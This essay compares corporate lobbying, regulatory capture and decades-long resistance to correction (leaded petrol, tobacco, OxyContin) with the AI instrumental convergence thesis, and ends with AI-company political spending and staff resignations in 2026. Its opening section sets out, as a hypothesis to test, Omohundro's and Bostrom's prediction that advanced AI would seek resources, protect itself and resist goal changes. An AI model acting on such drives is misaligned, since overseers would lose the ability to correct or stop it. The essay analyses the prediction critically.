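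Bankruptcy is crude feedback, however. It reflects only the costs that a company has to pay, so a mill that dumps its waste in a river may do very well. It can also come too late. Fan and colleagues compare Mao's officials with the staff of Lehman Brothers, the American investment bank, whose chief executive dismissed two chief risk managers who disagreed with him. Lehman went bankrupt in September 2008, but its failure helped spread a financial crisis to people who had never dealt with the bank.

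In many public services, bankruptcy would also hurt people who weren't responsible for the failure. In the 1990s a Conservative government set up a market in which British hospitals were to compete for work, but ministers kept intervening to stop the market from destabilizing the hospitals. They had some reason to, because when a town's only hospital closes, the patients lose at least as much as the managers who ran it badly.

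## Lobbying and regulatory capture

British ministers protected hospitals from the market because patients needed them. Companies also ask governments for protection, tax breaks and lighter rules, but mostly for their own benefit. Firms that make very different things all lobby for these, so lobbying looks like a real-world case of instrumental convergence.

In *The Basic AI Drives* (2007), the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro predicted that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will try to acquire resources, protect themselves from harm and stop others from changing their goals, unless designers explicitly counteract these drives. In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that even an agent that places no value on its own life has a reason to survive and to keep its present goal, because otherwise it will stop working towards that goal.

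The same reasoning applies to a company that sells insulin pumps and one that sells cement. Both can do more with lower taxes, and neither can sell anything if a regulator shuts it down. But Bostrom's main case is a superintelligence with no serious rivals. He says that gathering more resources may not be worthwhile for an agent that finds them hard to get, or that competes with others about as powerful as itself. Most companies are in that position. The instrumental convergence thesis is also disputed for AI, and the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow has used decision theory to examine it.

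### Three dollars each

Suppose Congress is considering a rule that would transfer $1 billion from 300 million people to one company. Each person would lose about $3.33. The company could spend $50 million on lobbying and still gain $950 million if the rule passed. An ordinary person would spend more than $3.33 worth of time finding out that the rule existed.

*The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), by the economist Mancur Olson, explains why the losers don't band together. A $30 million campaign against the rule would cost each person ten cents and save each $3.33. But someone who keeps her ten cents still gets the $3.33 if the campaign succeeds, and her ten cents makes almost no difference to whether it does. If most people reason this way, nobody runs the campaign. The company doesn't have this problem because it pays the whole cost of its lobbying and receives the whole gain. A thousand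 companies that stood to gain $1 million each would have a milder version of the public's problem.

Olson's argument limits what instrumental convergence can predict. Money would help the 300 million people with nearly all of their goals, yet they give up the $1 billion. An agent with good reason to want something may still have a stronger reason to leave the work of getting it to others.

### What industries ask for

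The central claim of *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), by the Chicago economist George Stigler, is that an industry usually acquires its own regulation, which is "designed and operated primarily for its benefit". Stigler drew on Olson's conclusion that a compact group of producers will organize better than scattered consumers (ProMarket, 2021). He listed four things industries want from the state: cash, barriers to new competitors, help against substitute products, and price-fixing.

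Stigler thought industries often prefer barriers against competitors to cash from the government. American quotas on imported oil cost consumers about $5 billion a year in higher prices, although he thought the industry would have been just as happy with $2.5 billion in cash. But existing refiners would have had to share a cash subsidy with every new refiner who entered the business. Another of his examples is the railways' campaign against trucks. In the early 1930s, Texas and Louisiana let a truck carry 14,000 pounds if it served only one railway station, but only 7,000 pounds if it served two or more and so competed with the trains, a difference that is hard to explain as a way to protect the roads.

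His broader evidence was weaker. He tested whether occupations obtained licensing laws earlier in states where they had more members and where more of those members lived in cities. He admitted the results were not robust, and more than half of his estimates were statistically insignificant. A ProMarket essay for the article's fiftieth anniversary says the article's most famous line is overstated.

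Sam Peltzman, another Chicago economist, later offered a milder version, which Conversable Economist (2022) summarizes. He points out that rules can protect the public and still favour large firms. Proving that a new drug is safe and effective is expensive, and an established company can bear the cost more easily than a small one. The Dodd-Frank banking reforms of 2010 aimed to make banks safer, but their cost led many smaller banks to leave the business. A company that welcomes regulation may therefore expect the rules to hurt its rivals more than itself.

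### The return on a tax holiday

The best-known estimate of the return on lobbying comes from a tax break. American companies owed tax of up to 35 per cent on foreign profits, but only when they brought the money home. In 2004 Congress let them do so once at no more than 5.25 per cent, and 843 companies brought back $312 billion. *Measuring Rates of Return for Lobbying Expenditures* (Alexander, Mazza and Scholz, 2009) used companies' audited tax disclosures to compare their savings with their spending on lobbying, and found a return of more than $220 for every dollar spent. According to a newspaper report reproduced in Tax Research UK's *22,000%* (2009), 93 companies spent about $283 million and saved over $62 billion. A University of Kansas press release, *Tax lobbying provides 22,000 percent return to multinational firms, KU researchers find* (2009), reported that the drug company Eli Lilly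 alone spent $8.52 million and saved more than $2 billion.

This calculation credits lobbying with every dollar saved. It also assumes that the companies would otherwise have paid the full rate, but many would have left the money abroad. Congress also had other reasons to cut taxes that year. The World Trade Organization had ruled an American export subsidy illegal, and repealing it would save the Treasury about $50 billion, which companies competed to claim.

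Chen, Gunny and Ramanna (2014), in *Return on political investment in the American Jobs Creation Act of 2004*, tried to estimate how much of each company's political spending was aimed at the tax holiday. They predicted this partly from how conservative the company's closest ally in Congress was, reasoning that a company needs to spend less on persuading someone who already favours low taxes. For the median company, an extra $1 million of lobbying was associated with $32.35 million in tax savings, about a seventh of the earlier estimate but still far more than most investments earn. The holiday was open to every company, however, so one that spent $1 million less on lobbying would not necessarily have lost $32.35 million. Most of the 843 companies that used the holiday were not among the 93 in the newspaper's figures, so some of them were probably free riders of the kind Olson described.

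### What clients pay lobbyists for

Many lobbyists used to work for the government. They say clients hire them for their expertise, while critics say clients are paying for their friends in office. *Revolving door lobbyists* (Blanes i Vidal, Draca and Fons-Rosen, 2012) separates these explanations by looking at lobbyists who used to work for a senator. When the senator leaves office, the lobbyist loses a contact in power but still knows just as much about how Congress works.

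Blanes i Vidal and colleagues used lobbying reports from 1998 to 2008 to compare lobbyists whose former bosses had left Congress with lobbyists whose former bosses belonged to the same party and chamber but stayed in office. A senator's departure cut the revenue from a former aide's clients by 24 per cent, or about $182,000 a year at the median. Revenue hadn't been falling beforehand, and it was still about 20 per cent down three years later. The loss was 36 per cent if the senator had sat on the Finance Committee and 31 per cent for the Appropriations Committee. There was no detectable loss for lobbyists whose senators had sat on neither committee.

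Clients pay for access to powerful people. They presumably expect favourable laws in return, but the study has no direct evidence that they get them.

### How to prove capture

Regulatory capture is a regulator's coming to serve the industry it regulates instead of the public. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, complain that people allege it far more often than they prove it. They ask anyone who alleges capture to do the following:

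- Say what the public interest requires, in a way that evidence could refute.
- Show that policy moved away from it and towards what the industry wanted.
- Show that the industry acted intentionally to bring this about, and plausibly caused an appreciable part of the change.

Richard Olney's often-quoted letter of 1892 fails this test because it shows only what he predicted. Olney, a corporate lawyer who soon became attorney general, advised a railway president not to seek the abolition of the commission that regulated railways. He wrote that the commission satisfied the public's demand for supervision while supervising almost nothing, and that it would come to share the railways' view as it grew older. Stigler's method also fails, because he inferred a regulation's purpose from who gained by it, and almost any regulation benefits somebody, including people who never asked for it.

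Carpenter and Moss think the American airline board came closest to meeting their standard for regulatory capture. Stigler had noted that the board hadn't allowed a single new major airline since its creation in 1938, but Carpenter and Moss think the evidence that the airlines caused this is incomplete.

Moss and Carpenter distinguish weak capture, where the public still gains from the regulation but less than it should, from strong capture, where the public would do better with no regulation or a completely new system. They suspect that most regulation is weakly captured and that strong capture is far less common. This is compatible with instrumental convergence, which predicts that companies will try to influence their regulators but not that they will succeed.

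### Why companies don't spend more

If political spending earned $220 or even $32 on the dollar, companies should be spending heavily on it. The economist Gordon Tullock raised this puzzle in 1972, and *Why is There so Little Money in U.S. Politics?* (Ansolabehere, de Figueiredo and Snyder, 2003) revisited it. Campaigns and parties raised about $3 billion for the 2000 elections, when the federal government was spending $2 trillion a year. Companies could donate through political action committees, which collect money mainly from the companies' managers. But 40 per cent of the 500 largest companies had no such committee, and only 4 per cent of committees' contributions to congressional candidates came near the legal limit of $10,000.

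Ansolabehere and colleagues think companies give little because donations buy little. They reviewed nearly forty studies of how contributions affect votes in Congress. In about three-quarters of the tests, donations had no significant effect or seemed to make legislators less supportive. They then ran their own test on votes that mattered to the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, and found that changes in donations to a legislator over time made no detectable difference to how that legislator voted. Most campaign money came from individuals, who gave an average of $115. Ansolabehere and colleagues see these donations as consumption, more like giving to charity than investing.

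The study's evidence is mostly about donations and recorded votes. A lobbyist may help a client more by getting a clause into a bill before anyone votes on it, as the tax holiday's supporters did. The study also predates the Supreme Court's 2010 *Citizens United* decision. Companies and very rich people have since become a major source of election money.

Companies also give up resources they already have. The 2004 law was meant to steer the returning money into investment and jobs in the United States. One study that Chen and colleagues cite found that for each dollar companies brought home, they paid out 60 to 92 cents more to shareholders, though another found little change in payouts. General Electric split itself into three companies between 2023 and 2024, and companies regularly agree to takeovers that end their independent existence. These examples are consistent with instrumental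 convergence, since money and survival are only means, and a company run for its owners should hand over cash that they can use better elsewhere. But they limit the analogy with a superintelligence. Bostrom argues that even an AI that wanted only 32 paperclips might keep gathering resources to recheck its count if it lost nothing by doing so, whereas a company's owners would want their money back.

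### AI companies in the 2026 elections

AI companies have recently become large political donors. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) counts more than $180 million that OpenAI, Anthropic and a few executives and investors donated before the 2026 midterms. The money went to groups that don't disclose their donors and to super PACs, which may spend unlimited amounts on elections if they don't coordinate with candidates.

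AI industry donors disagree about regulation. *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026) reports that super PACs backed by OpenAI and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz aimed to block state AI rules and punish lawmakers who proposed them. Anthropic announced in February 2026 that it was giving $20 million to Public First Action, which supports AI regulation. Both sides have also spent money on state races, according to *AI super PACs flood money into state elections* (Chenoweth, 2026).

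Election filings tracked in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) and summarized in Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026) show that the two main networks of AI super PACs, Public First and Leading the Future, together put $50.7 million into the primaries. They spent $21.3 million of this supporting or opposing one congressional candidate, Alex Bores, who had written an AI regulation bill in New York's legislature. He lost in June, though that doesn't show that the spending caused his defeat. By late October, Leading the Future had spent only $7.4 million on the general election and still had $34 million left. Sledge reported that AI super PACs were changing tactics because of a backlash from both parties. Most of the Republicans they backed then lost, including their biggest bet of the general election, in South Carolina (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general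 election bet lost in South Carolina*).

Both sides wanted political influence, as instrumental convergence predicts for agents with different aims, but only one was clearly resisting outside control. Anthropic may support regulation sincerely, or because it expects the rules to burden its competitors more. Some critics go further and call warnings about AI a plot to capture regulators. It would help to know whether Anthropic also supports rules that would burden it more than its competitors.

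### Planners, managers or survivors

Companies might seek political help because they plan ahead, because their managers benefit, or because the companies that didn't seek it have disappeared. The timing counts against this last explanation, selection, as the main one. More than fifty companies formed a coalition to lobby for the tax holiday and won it in the same two-year Congress in which the $50 billion became available. AI companies are spending money to influence laws that haven't passed yet, which only companies that plan ahead can do. Such companies can also copy a tactic that worked elsewhere, and Campaign Legal Center says the AI donors are following the cryptocurrency industry's recent example.

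Selection may still explain why the companies that gained most from the tax holiday were large, old and profitable. Political favours may have helped them outlast their competitors, or successful companies may have more foreign profits and more money for lobbyists. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would have to follow companies from their early years, including ones that failed.

Managers' self-interest is harder to rule out. Chen and colleagues mention that managers may spend company money on politics for their own enjoyment, much as they might on a grander office. If this were the main motive, companies whose owners watch them closely should spend less, and a company's political causes should change when it replaces its chief executive. Takeover bids offer another test, since a board that fights off a generous bid, as in Kuipers's example, probably isn't acting for the owners.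 In the AI industry, a company's aims are especially hard to distinguish from those of the people who run it, because executives and investors gave much of the political money themselves.

The best evidence for convergence comes from organizations that don't pursue profit. Stigler remarked that universities were skilled at obtaining public funds, which by then exceeded $3 billion a year. A university has no shareholders, but it lobbies for money much as a cement company does. So organizations with different goals seek the same resources, at least when they can get them easily and don't have to share them widely.

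There is less evidence that organizations protect their goals. When Craigslist adopted a poison pill to preserve its culture, its two controlling shareholders were protecting their own purpose. A tax break is weak evidence that a company is escaping correction, because it can want lower taxes without having done anything that needs correcting. Better evidence comes from companies such as the tobacco firms, which knew cigarettes were killing people and spent decades casting doubt on the danger.

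## How long it took to stop companies that caused mass harm

Tobacco companies fought efforts to correct them for decades, as did makers of other dangerous products, with varying success. Four dates make the cases easier to compare: when outsiders first had credible evidence of harm, when the company demonstrably knew of it, when a government imposed a lasting national restriction stronger than a warning label, and when sales ended or the company settled.

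### Leaded petrol

In the early 1920s General Motors wanted more powerful engines, but these "knocked" because the fuel ignited too early. Thomas Midgley, a GM researcher, found that adding tetraethyl lead stopped this. In October 1922, before the fuel went on sale, the chemist William Mansfield Clark warned the US Public Health Service that lead dust would collect in busy streets. According to Rosner and Markowitz's *A 'Gift of God'?*, one official suggested government experiments, but the director who would have run them objected that they might take a year and proposed relying on the industry's data. When the surgeon general asked for those data, Midgley admitted there were none, but he was confident that the average street would have too little lead to detect.

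GM then paid the US Bureau of Mines to study the exhaust. Under the first contract the bureau could report its conclusions fairly freely. By June 1924 GM had the right to comment on manuscripts before publication. Two months later the Ethyl Corporation, which GM had helped found, asked for and got the right to approve them. Bureau staff avoided the word "lead" in their own letters.

That October, five of the 49 workers at a Standard Oil plant in New Jersey died of lead poisoning within days, and 35 more had severe symptoms such as tremors and hallucinations. Midgley blamed workers for ignoring warnings. By April 1925, a medical committee was compiling poisoning cases from two plants for the companies (*Progress Report No. VI*, 1925). New York City banned the fuel for more than three years, and production stopped for over nine months in 1925. But the Bureau of Mines had already reported that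 the exhaust was no danger to the public, and sales resumed.

The Yale physiologist Yandell Henderson predicted in 1925 that leaded petrol would be in nearly universal use before the public or the government noticed the harm. His prediction had come true by 1950, according to Mielke (2018), in *Dynamic Geochemistry of Tetraethyl Lead Dust during the 20th Century*. For several decades, almost everyone who studied the question was paid by the industry, according to Needleman and Gee, in *Lead in petrol 'makes the mind give way'*. This lack of independent research makes the first of the four dates hard to choose. Good evidence that exhaust harmed the public, and not just factory workers, came only in the 1960s and 1970s. Counting from then, the American government took about ten years to act. But 1922 seems a fairer starting date, because officials knew then which experiments they needed and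 left them to the companies.

Congress passed a strong Clean Air Act in 1970, and the new Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) assigned two young employees to draft a lead rule. Bridbord and Hanson (2009), in *A Personal Perspective on the Initial Federal Health-Based Regulation to Remove Lead*, recall that a lobbyist offered Hanson a much better-paid job, and that lawyers for the main additive maker questioned Bridbord under oath for two days. Industry witnesses warned that as many as 50 refineries might close, but only one small, old refinery did. An environmental group won a court order forcing the EPA to decide within 30 days, and the agency issued its rule in December 1973. Judges struck the rule down in 1975, but a larger panel of the same court restored it in March 1976.

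The companies also lost the car makers as an ally. New cars needed catalytic converters from 1975 to meet limits on other pollutants, and lead ruins converters, so car makers needed unleaded fuel. Mielke considers this the reason lead came out of petrol. Bridbord and Hanson give their health rule more credit, because it reduced lead from older cars sooner and encouraged other countries to act. The share of young American children with high blood lead levels fell by 98 per cent between the late 1970s and 1999–2002. The United States banned leaded petrol for road cars in 1996. In 2002, 117 countries still used it, and the last, Algeria, stopped selling it in July 2021 (UNEP's *Era of leaded petrol over* (2021)).

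The United Nations Environment Programme estimates that the ban on leaded petrol prevents more than 1.2 million premature deaths a year. The figure is rough because researchers had to extrapolate from a few well-studied countries. In 2022 Michael McFarland, Matthew Hauer and Aaron Reuben used blood surveys, records of petrol use, and studies of how lead affects children to estimate that Americans alive in 2015 had lost 824 million IQ points, an average of 2.6 each.

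### Cigarettes

German researchers published studies in 1939 and 1943 that compared the smoking histories of people with and without lung cancer. English-speaking scientists took little notice of them until much later (*The hazards of smoking and the benefits of cessation*). In 1950 two larger studies, one by Ernst Wynder and Evarts Graham in the United States and one by Richard Doll and Austin Bradford Hill in Britain, found a strong association between cigarettes and lung cancer.

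The presidents of five American cigarette companies met in 1953 to plan a joint response. *Philip Morris USA Inc. v. United States*, a Department of Justice brief, summarizes what a court later found. The companies agreed not to advertise their cigarettes as less risky than one another's. In January 1954 they published "A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers" in newspapers across the country, promising to put people's health above every other consideration and to pay for objective research. They had already documented many known carcinogens in cigarette smoke.

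The agreement removed one of the main ways competition protects buyers, since a company with a safer cigarette would normally want to tell them about it. It also made the industry much more like a single agent than the oil companies in Russell's example were. The cigarette companies paid more than $600 million to the Tobacco Institute, which spoke for them publicly for four decades, and their chief executives sat on the committee that made the final decisions about its statements.

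In 1964 the US surgeon general, the government's chief public health officer, published a report that combined seven studies following people over time and found that smokers died of lung cancer 10.8 times as often as non-smokers (*Two Surgeon General's reports on smoking and cancer*). If half of all men smoked, there would be 10.8 lung cancer deaths among smokers for every one among non-smokers. If smoking explained the difference, it would have caused 9.8 of those 11.8 deaths, or 83 per cent. The American Tobacco Company had produced two studies that found no extra deaths among tobacco workers. The surgeon general's committee rejected both because they didn't record who smoked and compared the workers, who were fit enough to have jobs, with the whole population.

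In 1954 a scientist could still honestly doubt that cigarettes caused cancer. In *U.S. v. Philip Morris USA, Inc* (2006), the government's racketeering case against the tobacco companies, Judge Gladys Kessler found that scientists reached a consensus only with the 1964 Surgeon General's report. She also found that the companies had privately recognized the growing evidence before then, while denying it in public. They maintained for more than forty years that the link was an open question.

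It's unclear what it means for a company to know something. The appeals judges doubted that combining what different employees knew could prove a company's intent to deceive. They didn't have to settle the question, because the executives who made or approved the false statements knew about their own companies' research.

American cigarette packets carried a warning from 1966, and Congress banned cigarette advertising on radio and television from 1971. In 1998 the companies agreed to pay 46 states $206 billion over 25 years and to limit their marketing. According to the appeals court, they began to evade the agreement almost immediately. In 2006 Kessler ruled that they had broken the racketeering law, but the ruling cost them little. The government had already cut its demand from $130 billion to $14.5 billion (California Healthline, *Federal Judge Rules Against Tobacco Companies*), and Kessler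 said an earlier appeals ruling limited what she could order. She banned terms such as "light" and "low tar" and ordered the companies to publish corrective statements, which appeared in newspapers and on television only in 2017 and 2018 (*10 appalling tobacco facts*).

In 2014 the surgeon general estimated that smoking had killed more than 20 million Americans since the 1964 report, including deaths from secondhand smoke. The estimate used a more detailed version of the calculation above, with separate death rates for each disease. The damage went on for so long partly because lung cancer takes decades to develop, smokers become addicted, governments collect tobacco taxes, and politicians from tobacco-growing states protected the industry. Cigarettes are still legal, but public knowledge, higher taxes, advertising limits and smoke-free laws eventually reduced smoking from 42 per cent of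 American adults in 1965 to about 11 per cent in 2023.

### OxyContin

In 1996 Purdue Pharma, owned by the Sackler family, launched OxyContin, a strong opioid painkiller that releases its dose over twelve hours. The label suggested that slow release made abuse less likely, although Purdue had no trials showing this. People soon found they could crush a tablet and take the whole dose at once.

Purdue knew that people were abusing OxyContin before most outsiders did. Federal prosecutors found 117 notes in its records, written by sales staff from 1997 to 1999, that contained words such as "crush", "snort" or "street value". Executives later testified that they had first learned of the problem in 2000, when a federal prosecutor in Maine warned doctors about it. The prosecutors wanted to charge three executives with felonies, but senior Justice Department officials refused. In 2007 a Purdue affiliate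 pleaded guilty to misleading doctors and patients about the drug's risks and agreed to pay about $600 million, while the executives pleaded guilty to lesser offences. The public didn't see the prosecutors' evidence until 2018.

Like Midgley, Purdue blamed the victims. Richard Sackler, then its president, wrote in 2001 that the company should "hammer on the abusers in every way possible". This defence worked better than it had for lead, because many of the dead had never had a prescription for the drug, and many patients in severe pain needed it. Purdue also paid for much of doctors' education about pain.

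In the decade after the 2007 plea, the Sacklers took about $11 billion out of Purdue. Thousands of lawsuits pushed it into bankruptcy in 2019. The first settlement would have shielded the family from further lawsuits, but the Supreme Court rejected it in 2024 because a bankruptcy court can't release third parties from claims without the claimants' consent. A judge approved a new settlement of $7.4 billion in November 2025, most of it from the family. In October 2026 Richard Sackler and his wife failed to stop the sale of their Connecticut mansion, which is meant to help pay for the settlement (Colliander, 2026, *Sacklers lyxvilla ska säljas*). Cases against pharmacies and other drug companies continue, and some have led to settlements totaling $180 million (Law360, *Union Funds Seek Final OK For $180M In Opioid Deals*).

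The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention counts nearly 280,000 deaths from overdoses involving prescription opioids between 1999 and 2021. The count comes from death certificates, which often list several drugs and don't record who made them, so we can't use it to work out how many deaths Purdue caused. In 2022, Abby Alpert and three other economists estimated the effect of OxyContin's launch by comparing states. Five states required doctors to write opioid prescriptions on special triplicate forms, and Purdue marketed OxyContin less there. In the years after the launch, supplies of the drug in those states were less than half those elsewhere. Their overdose death rates had been higher than the rest of the country's before the launch, but soon fell below them. The economists concluded that OxyContin's launch and marketing explained a substantial share of overdose deaths over the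 next two decades.

Opioid deaths continued after Purdue was stopped. Many people who were already addicted had switched to heroin after the company made its OxyContin tablets harder to crush in 2010.

### Two faster corrections

The German company Grünenthal began selling thalidomide as a sedative in 1957, and pregnant women took it for morning sickness. By 1959 Grünenthal was receiving reports of nerve damage, which it played down. In November 1961 the paediatrician Widukind Lenz told the company he suspected the drug was causing severe limb defects in newborn babies. A newspaper published his suspicion, and Grünenthal withdrew thalidomide less than two weeks after his first warning. The drug stayed on sale in some other countries for several more months.

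Midgley also invented chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), later used in refrigerators and spray cans. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland calculated that CFCs would destroy the ozone high in the atmosphere that protects people from ultraviolet light. DuPont, the largest producer, disputed this but promised to stop making them if reputable evidence showed a danger to health. The United States banned most CFC sprays in 1978. British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica in 1985, and two years later governments agreed in the Montreal Protocol to cut CFC production. Rich countries ended almost all production by 1996 and poorer ones by 2010.

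Thalidomide caused a rare and conspicuous injury within months, so one doctor could trace it, and patients could take other sedatives. Ozone loss was invisible, slow and global, much like the harm from lead. But CFC producers had less reason to fight, because a few large chemical companies made most of the supply and expected to sell the substitutes too. Leaded petrol also began to disappear once a powerful industry needed it removed. By contrast, cigarette companies had no other product that could earn them as much, and OxyContin brought in most of Purdue's revenue.

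### The delays

For leaded petrol, cigarettes and OxyContin, the restrictions in this table are American. The thalidomide dates are for West Germany.

| Product | Outside evidence | Company knew | Lasting restriction | End or settlement | Years from evidence to restriction | Years from evidence to end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaded petrol | 1922 | 1924 (danger to workers) | 1976 | 1996 in the US, 2021 worldwide | 54 | 74 or 99 |
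| Cigarettes | 1950 | 1953 | 1971 | 2006 (judgment, still on sale) | 21 | 56 |
| OxyContin | 2000 | 1997 | 2007 | 2025 (settlement, still on sale) | 7 | 25 |
| CFCs | 1974 | No clear case of hidden knowledge | 1978 | 1996 in rich countries, 2010 worldwide | 4 | 22 or 36 |
| Thalidomide | 1961 | 1959 (nerve damage) | 1961 | 1961 | Less than 1 | Less than 1 |

The three long delays get shorter over time, but they don't clearly show progress. No American agency had clear authority over lead in petrol until 1970, whereas the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had to approve OxyContin before Purdue could sell it. OxyContin's seven years also start in 2000, and outsiders might have acted three years earlier if they had been able to read the sales notes from 1997. The public waited much longer for the tobacco companies' documents, which began to come out in large numbers only in 1994, partly through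 a whistleblower.

### The social media trials

Thousands of families, school districts and states are suing social media companies in the United States over harm to young users. In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube liable for harming a young woman who said she had become addicted to their platforms as a child. A New Mexico jury had found against Meta the day before (Common Dreams' *'Earthquake for Big Tech'* (2026)). The Los Angeles case is a bellwether, a test case that helps both sides judge what similar claims are worth.

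The jury awarded $6 million, about what Meta alone takes in every 15 minutes. In June the judge refused to overturn the verdict or order a new trial (Sunil, *Google and Meta denied new trial in social media addiction lawsuit*, 2026). Meta appealed, and YouTube joined it in July (ABC News, *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction*, 2026), so higher courts could still reverse the result.

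An early verdict against a social media company may change little. In 1988 a New Jersey jury awarded $400,000 to the widower of Rose Cipollone, a smoker who had died of lung cancer. It was the first such award against a cigarette company, but an appeals court overturned it and the family dropped the case in 1992. The scientific evidence about social media is also weaker than the evidence about cigarettes was by 1988. A jury can reasonably decide that a platform harmed one person while researchers still disagree about its average effect on teenagers.

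### The cases nobody remembers

Leaded petrol, cigarettes and OxyContin are famous because they did so much harm, partly because nobody stopped them for so long. They are therefore a poor guide to how long it usually takes to stop a harmful product. Suppose 1,000 harmful products go on sale, and at the end of each year regulators or customers stop half of those that remain. The average product lasts two years, but people write books about the one or so still on sale after ten.

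Drug withdrawals provide a better sample. A 2016 study by Igho Onakpoya, Carl Heneghan and Jeffrey Aronson covered 462 medicines that companies or governments had withdrawn since 1953 because of side effects. The median time from the first report of harm to the first withdrawal was six years, and for a quarter of the medicines it was fifteen years or more. Long delays are therefore fairly common, even among products most people have never heard of. This sample has a gap too, since it leaves out harmful drugs that are still on sale.

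Some warnings also turn out to be wrong. In a chapter of the European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2013), Steffen Foss Hansen and Joel Tickner examined 88 supposed false alarms and judged that only four really were false alarms. That is a reason to take early warnings seriously, though other reviewers might have counted differently.

### Harms that can and cannot be undone

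A late correction still does a lot of good if the harm is reversible. Doll and his colleagues followed British doctors for fifty years and found that smokers who quit at 50 gained about six years of life, and those who quit at 30 gained about ten, nearly all the years they stood to lose. The ozone layer is also recovering, although scientists don't expect the Antarctic hole to close until about 2066.

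Children's blood lead fell quickly once petrol contained less lead, but Needleman and Gee report that most of the effects on a child's brain are permanent. Lead also remains in city soil, where it can poison children born long after the ban.

Even a fast response can come too late when the harm is permanent. Grünenthal withdrew thalidomide within two weeks of Lenz's warning, but it had been selling the drug for four years, and about 10,000 children worldwide were born with defects. The United States had only a few dozen known cases, because an FDA reviewer, Frances Kelsey, had refused to approve the drug without better evidence that it was safe. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell suggest updating a robot's objective as it operates, but an update can also come too late if the robot has already caused permanent harm.

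Testing before sale makes patients wait longer for drugs that turn out to be safe and useful. How well it prevents harm depends on who controls it. The Bureau of Mines began studying leaded petrol in 1923, early enough to have prevented nearly all of the damage, but the companies selling it paid for the research and could veto what the bureau published.

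## How people inside institutions resist

An institution can act only through the people who work for it, and those who object to its actions can leave, complain or refuse. Frances Kelsey kept thalidomide off the American market by refusing to approve it. But Bureau of Mines staff studying leaded petrol went along with the companies and left the word "lead" out of their own letters.

### Leaving and complaining

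In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman called leaving a failing organization "exit" and trying to change it from within "voice". Customers exit by switching brands, and employees by resigning. He used "loyalty" to mean an attachment that makes people slower to leave, which gives their efforts to change the organization time to work.

Hirschman argued that when people can easily leave an institution ("exit"), pressure from complaints ("voice") can weaken. The Nigerian state railway ran badly even though trucks competed for its freight. The customers who cared most about good service would have complained the loudest, but they were also the first to switch to trucks. Their departure didn't force the railway to improve, because the government covered its losses.

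The same thing can happen among employees. Suppose nine engineers vote on whether a product is safe to release, and five vote against. If two of those five resign in protest before the vote becomes final, the remaining engineers will approve the release by four votes to three.

Managers have more reason to listen to people who could leave, so trapping people doesn't help get them heard. The villagers in China's famine could neither leave nor safely complain.

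People can also stay in their jobs and refuse an order on grounds of conscience. Unlike a complaint, a refusal has an effect even if it persuades nobody, because the manager has to find someone else to do the work.

### How often people object

Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales studied 216 alleged frauds at large American companies in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010). Employees accounted for 17 per cent of detections, compared with 10 per cent for auditors and 7 per cent for the Securities and Exchange Commission, the government's financial regulator. In 82 per cent of the cases with a named employee whistleblower, the company fired the whistleblower, pushed them into quitting or significantly changed their duties. Employees exposed a larger share of frauds in health care, where the law often lets them keep part of the money the government recovers.

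These figures cover only frauds that came to light. In *How Pervasive Is Corporate Fraud?* (2023), the same economists looked at companies that had to change auditors when the accounting firm Arthur Andersen collapsed, and so came under unusually close scrutiny. The economists estimated that about two-thirds of corporate frauds normally go undetected.

The best-known evidence on refusal comes from experiments that the psychologist Stanley Milgram began at Yale in 1961. An experimenter told each volunteer to give a man in another room a stronger electric shock every time he answered a question wrongly. The man was an accomplice and the shocks were fake. In the version Milgram published in 1963, 26 of 40 volunteers continued to the highest switch, marked 450 volts.

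Small changes to the set-up greatly changed how many volunteers continued. When two accomplices posing as volunteers refused to go on, only 4 of 40 real volunteers went to the end. When the volunteer did a minor task and someone else pressed the switch, 37 of 40 went to the end. An organization that divides a harmful job into small tasks can therefore expect fewer refusals, although one open refusal may encourage others.

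Later research has weakened Milgram's conclusions without overturning them. While researching *Behind the Shock Machine* (2013) in his archive, Gina Perry found that the experimenter often departed from his script to press people who wanted to stop. She and her colleagues later reported that volunteers who believed the shocks were real were more likely to refuse. The psychologists Alexander Haslam and Stephen Reicher argue that people continued because they believed in the scientific project, and that a direct order tended to make them stop. But when Jerry Burger repeated the first part of the experiment in 2009, 70 per cent of participants were ready to continue past 150 volts, compared with 82.5 per cent in Milgram's version.

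### Whether to quit an AI company

Employees of AI companies have recently tried both speaking up and leaving. More than 1,300 of them signed a letter in July 2026 calling for tools to deliberately slow automated AI development, as Nolan reports in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* (2026). In September, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and said he was leaving the industry. He had researched how to train models there and, before that, at OpenAI. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly. In his view, Anthropic's staff understood the danger but were racing to build superintelligence first because they thought no rival would be as careful.

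Coxon gave up his Anthropic shares by leaving two months before any of them vested, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), though he kept his shares in OpenAI. He said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but he feared that competition would lead it to cut corners later.

Two senior colleagues publicly agreed with much of what he said but stayed at Anthropic. One of them, Evan Hubinger, who leads its alignment research, put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade above 10 per cent. According to Stanciuc's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (2026), Hubinger believed the company was trying its best but did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. He considered the risk from current models low. Anthropic replied that it had "some of the strongest safeguards in the industry" and supported a lawful, verifiable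 way for companies to pace their releases together, according to City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push*.

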